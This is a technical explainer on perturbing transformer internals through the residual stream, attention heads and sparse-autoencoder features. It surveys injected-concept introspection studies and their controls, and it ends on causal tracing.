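# Perturbing language models from the inside: residual stream, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

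## Where a transformer can be perturbed and what makes a test case

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To get these probabilities, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run the model, look at its activations, and overwrite some of them before the computation continues. In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one part of the computation in this way and compares the outcome with an ordinary run on the same text.

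Such experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's techniques into observational ones, which read internal states to show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which modify a state to show what the model uses. Researchers have used interventions mainly to find out whether a given component causes a behaviour and, more recently, whether a model can report a change to its own internal state. Testing a model's reports requires a case in which somebody already knows the right answer.

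Researchers most often alter the residual stream, the attention heads and the features of a sparse autoencoder. The residual stream and attention heads are parts of the decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. The sparse autoencoder is a separate tool that researchers attach to the transformer.

### The residual stream

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector of $d$ numbers. The model keeps one such vector for every token position, and a stack of layers updates it. This running vector is the residual stream. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for its value at position $i$ after layer $l$. One layer then makes two additions:

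$$m_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l-1)})\big)_i$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(m_i)\big)$$

Attn is the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Norm rescales each sublayer's input to a standard size. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of intervention methods, omits Norm from these equations for simplicity, while *Weight Patching* (2026) includes it. Norm is worth including for perturbations because it determines how much of a change in a vector's length reaches the next sublayer.

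After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each position's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes a prediction at every position, but only the last position's prediction is used to continue the text.

Both sublayers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. This makes perturbation worthwhile, because a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer can still be present at the final layer.

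Real streams are wide, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. For calculation by hand, take a state with four dimensions at one layer and one position:

$$h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$$

Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 0 + 1} = \sqrt{26}$, about 5.1. In a real model, individual coordinates such as the 3 and the 4 usually have no meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore work with directions. Along the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, for instance, $h$ has a component of $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$.

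### Attention heads

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position $i$ the head takes the dot product of its query with the keys of the positions it may attend to, turns these scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and uses them to average the values, $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The sublayer then concatenates the results of its $H$ heads and multiplies the concatenated vector by an output matrix $W_O$. The paper's model was 512 dimensions wide and had eight heads with 64 dimensions each.

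This description makes the heads look entangled, since one matrix mixes all of them. Elhage and colleagues showed that they are separable. Cut $W_O$ into blocks, one for each head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} W_O^k\, r_i^k$$

Each head thus adds its own vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can change one head's vector without changing the others. The researcher must do this before the multiplication by $W_O$, while the heads' outputs are still concatenated. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steered a model's output at this point because the model tolerated stronger perturbations there than at the MLP output.

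An attention head moves information from the residual stream at one token to the stream at another. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which tokens it reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single direction in the stream, or a single neuron in an MLP, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull these apart. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. With the state $h$ as input, the encoder and decoder are

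$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(h) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(h)\, d_j$$

The number $f_j(h)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on this token. The vector $d_j$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the feature's decoder direction, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) normalises to length one. The dictionary size $M$ is far larger than $d$. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ and penalises the use of many features at once. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, it minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

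The function $\sigma$ prevents negative activations and helps keep the number of active latents small. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the common choices: ReLU, which turns negative values into zero; TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest values; and JumpReLU, which turns everything below a positive threshold into zero. It calls the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that researchers hope they correspond to. "Feature" is the more common word, but a feature is whatever helped with reconstruction during training, and it may not match such a concept.

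Suppose only two entries of a toy dictionary respond to $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$, one with direction $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and one with $d_2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Let the encoder take the component of $h$ along each direction, with no bias terms, which gives raw values of 5 and 1. A JumpReLU with threshold 2 keeps the 5 and drops the 1, so $f_1 = 5$, $f_2 = 0$ and $\hat h = 5\, d_1 = (3, 4, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $h - \hat h = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Real SAEs also leave an error, and anyone who alters a feature has to decide what to do with it.

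### How far a change can reach

The architecture limits where a perturbation can have effects. MLPs process each position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains, so only attention can carry a change from one position to another. Before the softmax, a mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. A head at position $i$ can therefore draw only on positions $j \le i$, so a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones.

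If an experimenter gives a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and alters the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 10, nothing changes in layers 1 to 10, which have already run. From layer 11 on, the altered vector carries forward at "Tower", and attention heads at "is" and "in" can read it. The states at "The" and "Eiffel" stay the same at every layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) includes this ordering in its definition of a patched run: the model computes its activations in their usual order, the experimenter's value replaces the computed one at the chosen location, and the computation continues from there.

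If the states before the altered position differ from those of an ordinary run, the code has modified the wrong place. A change at "Tower" after the last layer cannot affect the next token, because no attention layers remain to carry it to "in". Only the last position has access to the whole input, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full prompt.

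### Hooks, prompts and generated tokens

Researchers make these changes with forward hooks, which are temporary functions that the software calls whenever a chosen module, such as a layer, finishes its computation. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the function receives the module, its input and its output. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, it may return nothing, in which case the output stands, or a modified output, which the rest of the network then uses. Editing the input in the hook doesn't affect the module's computation, which has already finished. Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling the handle's remove function removes the hook. The hook doesn't change the model's weights, but if the researcher forgets to remove it, it alters every later run, including those the researcher believes are clean.

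The timing of a hook matters as much as its location. A model processes text in two phases, which *Moment-KV* (2026) describes in detail. During prefill, it processes all $M$ prompt tokens in one parallel pass and stores the keys and values from its attention heads. During decoding, it produces one token at a time. Each new token passes through the layers alone, attends to the stored keys and values, and adds its own, so the store holds $M + T$ entries after $T$ steps.

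When a hook alters a prompt position during prefill, the effect of removing it afterwards depends on whether the software caches keys and values. If it does, the layers above the hook compute their keys and values from the altered state and cache them, so every later token can still attend to them. If the software instead reruns the whole text for each new token, removing the hook also removes the change.

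Published designs differ on whether to perturb the model while it processes the prompt or while it generates tokens. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), a framework that alters a model and then asks it what changed, applies hooks during prompt processing and leaves the later generation steps alone. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), in its comparison experiments, adds a vector to each new token throughout decoding. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) also steers only during decoding. The model encodes all but the final prompt token without steering, so the first steered step processes a single token that attends to an unaltered context. This is meant to change how the model uses the prompt without changing how it encodes it.

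During generation, a perturbation can also affect later computation through the text. If it leads the model to choose a different token, the model then processes that token like any other. A researcher who wants to know whether something persisted inside the network has to separate it from the effects of the changed text.

### Operators and doses

An operator is what an experimenter does at a site. Six operators cover nearly all the published work. The third column applies each to $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$ or, for the clamp, to the toy feature whose value on $h$ was 5.

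| Operator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $h \leftarrow 0$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| Scale | $h \leftarrow \alpha h$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(1.5, 2, 0, 0.5)$ |
| Noise | $h \leftarrow h + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = (0.4, -1.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ gives $(3.2, 3.4, 0.3, 1.1)$ |
| Replace | $h \leftarrow h'$, with $h'$ from another run or an average | $h' = (1, 4, 2, 0)$ gives $(1, 4, 2, 0)$ |
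| Add | $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$ | $\alpha = 2$, $v = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(3, 4, 2, 1)$ |
| Clamp | $f_j \leftarrow c$ | $f_1$ goes from 5 to $c = 10$ |

The first five operators apply equally well to a head's result $r_i^k$ in place of $h$. The clamp fixes an SAE feature at a chosen value whatever the input, and the experimenter must then carry the new value back into the residual stream. Ablation and activation patching are uses of these operators. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from the same site in another run.

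The dose is the strength that the experimenter sets, written $\alpha$, $\sigma$ or $c$. Adding a vector has no effect at $\alpha = 0$, whereas scaling has no effect at $\alpha = 1$ and becomes more drastic in both directions from there, so Ferrara orders scaling doses by their distance from one. A larger dose does not always have a larger effect. Doubling all of $h$ leaves the next sublayer's input almost unchanged because Norm removes the extra length, although whatever later layers add will be only half as large relative to the doubled state. For an added vector, a sensible $\alpha$ depends on the model and the layer, and researchers have to find it by trial.

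### The parts of a test case

Ferrara defines a measurement by five elements: a prompt, an internal object, an operator, a question to the model, and a function that scores the answer. Ferrara also records the layer and the random seed. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) defines the object more strictly, as a site specified by layer, component, token position and the slice of the activation that the intervention acts on, so "layer 20" alone is not enough. Together with the runs needed for comparison, this gives nine parts. The right-hand column lists them for a case modelled on an example from Lincroft and colleagues, in which a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

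| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "The Colosseum is in the city of" |
| Site | Residual stream after layer 20, last token of "Colosseum" |
| Operator | Replace with the state at "Tower" from the other prompt |
| Dose | Full replacement |
| Baseline run | No change; the model predicts "Rome" |
| Altered run | The replacement takes place; the model predicts "Paris" |
| Sham run | The hook fires and writes the position's own state back |
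| Control perturbation | A random vector of the same length at the same site |
| Measured outcome | Change in the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" |

The outcome is a difference between two runs. Zhang and colleagues write it as $\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde o)) - F(o)$, where $F$ is a number computed from the model's output, $o$ is the original activation and $\tilde o$ is the altered one. Their framework also measures the effect on unrelated prompts, because an intervention that makes the model output "Paris" on every prompt is little evidence of how it handles the Colosseum in particular.

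A sham run repeats every step of a test run except the alteration. In a deterministic setting, its output should match the baseline exactly, and a mismatch means the apparatus itself is disturbing the model. Sham runs are essential when the outcome is the model's own report. A model that says "yes, something changed" in every altered run seems to detect the alteration, unless it also says so in every sham run. Ferrara therefore pairs altered and sham runs on the same items and scores only the difference between the answers.

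The control perturbation tests whether any damage of similar size would have had the same effect. It is usually a random vector of the same length as the tested perturbation. Ferrara considers this too weak, because a random direction tends to disturb the model less than a meaningful one of the same length. Ferrara prefers a control that changes the output as much as the tested perturbation does (impact matching).

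Sometimes the measured outcome is an internal state, which researchers read with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations with known labels. The probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies $h$ by the sign of the result. With $w = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $b = -1$, it separates the original $h$, which scores $-1$, from the state $(3, 4, 2, 1)$ in the "add" row, which scores $+1$. In two models of about seven billion parameters, Ferrara's probes classified activations by whether an intervention had taken place, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend following a probe with an intervention.

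### What the experimenter knows

In most research on a model's internals, the right answer is itself a conjecture. Someone who believes that a model is representing Paris has inferred it from the output or from a probe, and the inference may be wrong. In a perturbation experiment the ground truth is, in Ferrara's phrase, "imposed rather than inferred". The experimenter made the change and can therefore state its site, operator and dose without a theory of the model. This is why altered runs can serve as test cases with known answers.

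The key records only the change. We know that $h$ went from $(3, 4, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 4, 2, 1)$, but finding out what the extra 2 does in the layers above takes an experiment. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives an example from a small model, Pythia 160M, early in its training. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model preferred "John" to the correct "Mary" by 0.753 logits on average. Replacing the residual state at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a different name there shifted the balance towards the correct name by 0.953. A random vector of the same length as the original state shifted it by 0.920, so disrupting the old state accounted for nearly all of the effect. Because the replacement overwrites the whole vector, it could not show which information in the old state had caused the error.

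An intervention may also create a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide variety of intervention methods often push states outside the model's natural range. Some of these departures are harmless, because the later layers respond as they would to a natural state. Others activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation, and the altered run can then behave just as the researcher's hypothesis predicts, for reasons unrelated to how the model handles ordinary text.

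## Adding a concept vector to the residual stream

A model's statements about its own internal state are usually impossible to check. Models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts, and they can produce such descriptions whether or not anything inside them corresponds. To have a known internal state to check against, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Anthropic announced the work on 29 October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the full method.

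### Building the vector

To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, including "desks" and "gondolas", and subtracted the average of those recordings from the one for "dust". This cancels what the requests have in common and leaves roughly the difference that the word "dust" makes. He built vectors for 50 words this way and always added a vector at the layer it came from.

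Suppose the states have four dimensions, the state for "dust" is $(2, 1, 3, 0)$, and the average for the other words is $(2, 1, 0.5, 0)$. The difference is $(0, 0, 2.5, 0)$, which has length 2.5. Dividing by that length gives the direction $v = (0, 0, 1, 0)$.

A concept vector can carry meanings besides the intended one, as Lindsey acknowledges. A basic check is to add the vector while the model writes freely and see whether the model brings up the concept. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this before their main experiments in *Latent Introspection* (2026), and their "cat" vector made the model talk about cats.

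### Choosing the dose

The same strength can add vectors of quite different lengths in different papers. Lindsey multiplied the raw difference by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, so at strength 2 the toy difference adds $(0, 0, 5, 0)$. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) first scaled each vector to length one, so a strength of 2 would add only $(0, 0, 2, 0)$.

Neither convention relates the addition to the state it changes. A vector of length 2 is 40% of a state of length 5, but only 0.4% of a state of length 500. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran into this problem. They used vectors of length one for Llama and Qwen models but left the vectors for Google's Gemma 3 at their raw length, because Gemma's residual states are so long. Scaling by the typical length of the state makes the exception unnecessary:

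$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r v$$

The concept vector $v$ has length one, $r$ is the average length of the states on ordinary text at the layer being changed, and $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of $r$. For example, if a state is $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$, with $r = 5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $v = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, then the added vector $\alpha r v$ has length $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, and $h$ becomes $(3, 4, 2, 1)$.

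The table compares a very small and a very large dose added to the same state. The last column includes the effect of Norm, which shrinks the state's original contents when the added vector makes the state longer.

| $\alpha$ | New state | Change in direction | Original coordinates after Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $(3, 4, 0.1, 1)$ | 1° | almost 100% of their former size |
| 0.4 | $(3, 4, 2, 1)$ | 21° | 93% |
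| 4 | $(3, 4, 20, 1)$ | 76° | 25% |

As $\alpha$ increases, the next sublayer's input goes from almost unchanged to mostly the concept vector, with little of the text left. Useful values lie in between, but the same $\alpha$ can have different effects for different directions.

### The injected-thoughts trials

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. After a fixed reply of "Ok.", the researcher announces trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The hook adds the vector from the line break before "Trial 1" through the end of the answer, so the vector does not affect how the model processes the explanation of the experiment.

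For every combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with randomly chosen concepts. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought and named the right concept. The affirmation could not come after the concept word. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then changed its answer, so it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

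Naming the concept would by itself be weak evidence that a model had registered anything about its own state, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the term "causal bypassing" for an intervention that produces an accurate-looking report in this way. The yes-or-no part of the question is harder to bypass because the "bread" vector has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection, an argument reported in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

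Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Versions of the same models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised many false alarms. Base models, which had only been pretrained, did too, and none of them scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted the false alarms.

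Only Anthropic can alter the activations of Claude models, so other researchers repeated the test on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), the largest replication, used 821 concepts. Singh and colleagues asked the model to answer 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection. The table gives Lederman and Mahowald's rates at the best layer, averaged over injection strengths, and the other two studies' rates at the best combination of layer and strength.

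| Model | Study | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Singh and colleagues | 35.8% | – | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Singh and colleagues | 10.9% | – | 0% |
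| Qwen2.5-72B | Singh and colleagues | 0% | – | 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Lindsey counted incoherent answers as failures, whereas Lederman and Mahowald excluded them before calculating their rates. Still, the figure to compare with Claude's 20% is Qwen's 13.9%, not its 53.9%.

### What changes with strength, layer and wording

At low strengths, Claude usually denied noticing anything. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best in Opus 4.1, although it failed to report some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. In some trials the vector clearly affected the answer even though the model denied noticing it. With the "ocean" vector, for example, Opus 4.1 denied an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths the concept dominated the output, and the model ignored the question, wrote as though it were a person who ate vegetables, or produced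 garbled text. Raising the strength until every trial shows a visible effect therefore goes past the range in which the model can still answer.

Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but this depth isn't best for every model. Both of Lederman and Mahowald's models reported injections most often at layer 30, and Singh and colleagues' search selected layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the difference may come from the injection's relative strength. Residual-stream states usually grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a larger fraction of the state at layer 2 than at layer 60. Scaling by $r$ at each layer would separate the effects of depth and relative strength.

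The results also depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to have noticed the concept in just 2 of 50 answers. To test whether the model says "yes" merely because this lets it go on to talk about the concept, Lindsey also instructed it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. A "no" would then also let it talk about the injected concept, but the detection rate stayed at 18%.

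### Which positions to alter, and when to stop

If the injection continues while the model answers, it keeps pushing the model towards the concept word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this effect in Qwen3-235B by switching the injection off at the last token of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and above, so the continued push accounted for much of the correct naming.

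Singh and colleagues also altered activations only at the end of the prompt in most models, because altering them at the generated tokens made the output unintelligible. This limitation matters little for a yes-or-no test, since the first generated token already contains the answer. In Gemma, however, altering the prompt activations alone had no effect even on neutral requests, so they altered activations during generation as well.

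Researchers can test more specific questions by adding the vector over a shorter span of positions. Lindsey gave models a line such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." and added the vector for an unrelated word only at that line's tokens. One prompt asked what word the model thought about while reading the line, and another asked it to repeat the line. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text.

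In a related test, Lindsey wrote a word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. Opus 4.1 more often claimed it was intentional when Lindsey had also added the "bread" vector to the line before the reply. He used vectors for unrelated words as a control. Adding the "bread" vector after the reply, on the tokens of the question, didn't have the same effect, so what a vector does at a given layer depends on which tokens receive it.

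### Asking after the injection has ended

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, during a first exchange whose text was fixed in advance. They stopped adding the vector before the second turn, which continued from the stored keys and values. In that turn they asked whether someone had injected a concept, started the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

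In this design, the perturbation ends before the model responds, and the context contains no steered output that could reveal it. The two kinds of trial differ only in their stored keys and values.

With no extra information in the prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how earlier computations remain available through stored keys and values. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points, to 0.8%. Text that only made the model more agreeable would have raised both figures. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was $(39.9 + 99.2)/2$, or roughly 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

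This was one of 24 prompts, and the others gave accuracies from 50.1% to 84%. The best result came from a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text. A poetic document raised the rate of "yes" answers to 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept then lowered that rate. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below chance. Testing only one badly chosen prompt can hide a real sensitivity to injection, and reporting only the best of the 24 would exaggerate it.

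The effect was much clearer inside the model than in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to states at earlier layers to turn them into token predictions. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and fell in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in larger models. Even when the final answer was "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on ordinary trials.

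### A general shift towards "yes"

An injected vector might raise the probability of "yes" regardless of the question. Hahami and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's. They added a concept vector at the tokens of one sentence, asked "Did you detect an injected thought at SENTENCE 1?" and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO".

Without an injection, the logit of "YES" was 3.96 below that of "NO". Hahami and colleagues counted an injected trial as a detection if the gap narrowed. By this measure, accuracy reached 97.3% for injections at layer 0 and strength 5. They then repeated the injections with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the gap narrowed by 3.22 on the factual questions and by 3.19 on the question about injections. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two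 shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

The score of 97.3% was also misleading because the model moved towards the right answer but usually still didn't give it. After a shift of 3.19, the average gap was still $-3.96 + 3.19 = -0.77$, so "NO" remained ahead. If "YES" and "NO" were the only possible answers, the probability of "YES" would have risen from about 2% to 32%.

Lindsey had run the same kind of control on Opus 4.1, with 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But his control relied on generated answers, which can stay the same even when the logits shift. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit gap between "yes" and "no" on every question. On a question where the gap starts at $-4$, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 27%. On a question where it starts at $-12$, the probability rises only to about 0.01%, which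 generated answers are unlikely to reveal. Control questions therefore need roughly the same starting gap as the test question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections moved "yes" by less than 0.2 points on plain factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points. In several conditions, "yes" moved more on the questions people often get wrong than on the question about injections.

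In Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the real one more closely. They asked whether another model had received an injection, whether the model now felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers the model affirmed an injection into another model as often as one into itself, so it is doubtful that it detected injections at those layers. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it said yes to the hands question in 29% of trials and to the cow question in 16.3%, and it said yes to the real question more often than to any of the controls. The logit lens also gives evidence against a general shift toward "yes", since injections lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" on ordinary factual questions in both of their models.

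Hahami and colleagues' result therefore undermines yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found the same confound in other small open models but noted that it may not arise in larger ones. The 8B model still showed some sensitivity to injections. When two sentences received injections of different strength, it picked the stronger one with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it could also locate an injection among ten sentences. A general preference for "yes" can't explain either result. Both abilities depended on injection at early layers, and the comparison of strengths fell to chance beyond layer 10.

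### An altered state or an odd prompt

Lindsey's trials are either ordinary or injected. A model that answers perfectly might be detecting changes in its activations, or it might equally be reacting to anything strange. Lindsey himself suggests a general anomaly detector as one possible mechanism. To distinguish these explanations, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone and added text before the prompt. This text told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and had to bring it up.

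When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of gaslight trials and only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's responses when the prompt described the experiment as a conversation.

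| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

In trials with an injected concept vector, the model chose the right explanation only slightly more often than the wrong one. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. But the rate varied widely between concepts, and the model performed near chance when the prompt was worded differently.

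The injection still causes the report, because ordinary and injected trials contain the same text and any difference in the answers must come from the activations. The two-way test can't show that the model is reporting on its activations in particular. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack this ability, and they expect training could teach models to separate the two conditions.

Passing the three-way test wouldn't be conclusive either. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeds a certain length, which would catch many injections without monitoring anything else. They suggest testing this explanation with long states that contain no injection and with injections that leave the length unchanged. In the toy case, multiplying $(3, 4, 2, 1)$ by 0.93 restores the original length of about 5.1 and keeps the new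 direction.

### Detection without the content

A model might detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald examined the models' wrong guesses, which should have been related to the injected concept if the models had partial access to it. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, regardless of the concept injected. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words.

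The timing fits this account. Qwen often answered "yes" or "no" with its first token, but its guesses at the concept came later. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the fixed reply "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, which raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly first and arrive at the concept by other means, mostly because the vector keeps pushing them towards it.

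Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. After removing the vector, they gave Qwen-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one it had received. At a late layer and with the most favourable prompt, the logit lens gave the right number for "programming" 99.9% of the time and for "death" 89% of the time, but never for "cats" or "bread". Information about the concept had clearly survived in the stored keys and values. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may simply have made some concepts more probable, so the model could favour the right item without recognising that it came from an injection. In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, as expected if the two had a common source. The two larger models that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested showed no significant link between detection and identification.

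Lederman and Mahowald's results are consistent with models detecting injections, at least in large models and at the layers that pass their controls. But detection doesn't extend to every state that an experimenter can inject. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained decodable where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could learn to name the state without error. Without this training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from a single excess of 2.2 percentage points.

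## Replacing or corrupting residual-stream states

Adding a concept vector leaves the original state in place. Researchers can also overwrite a state or corrupt it with noise to see what the model loses. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found where a model recalls facts by corrupting and restoring states, a method they called causal tracing. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

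### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves its hidden states. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which are the token vectors that enter the first layer. The noise affects the rest of the network, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run also starts from noisy embeddings, but a hook restores the clean state at one layer and one token position before the later layers run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carries information that helps produce the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the model holds such information.

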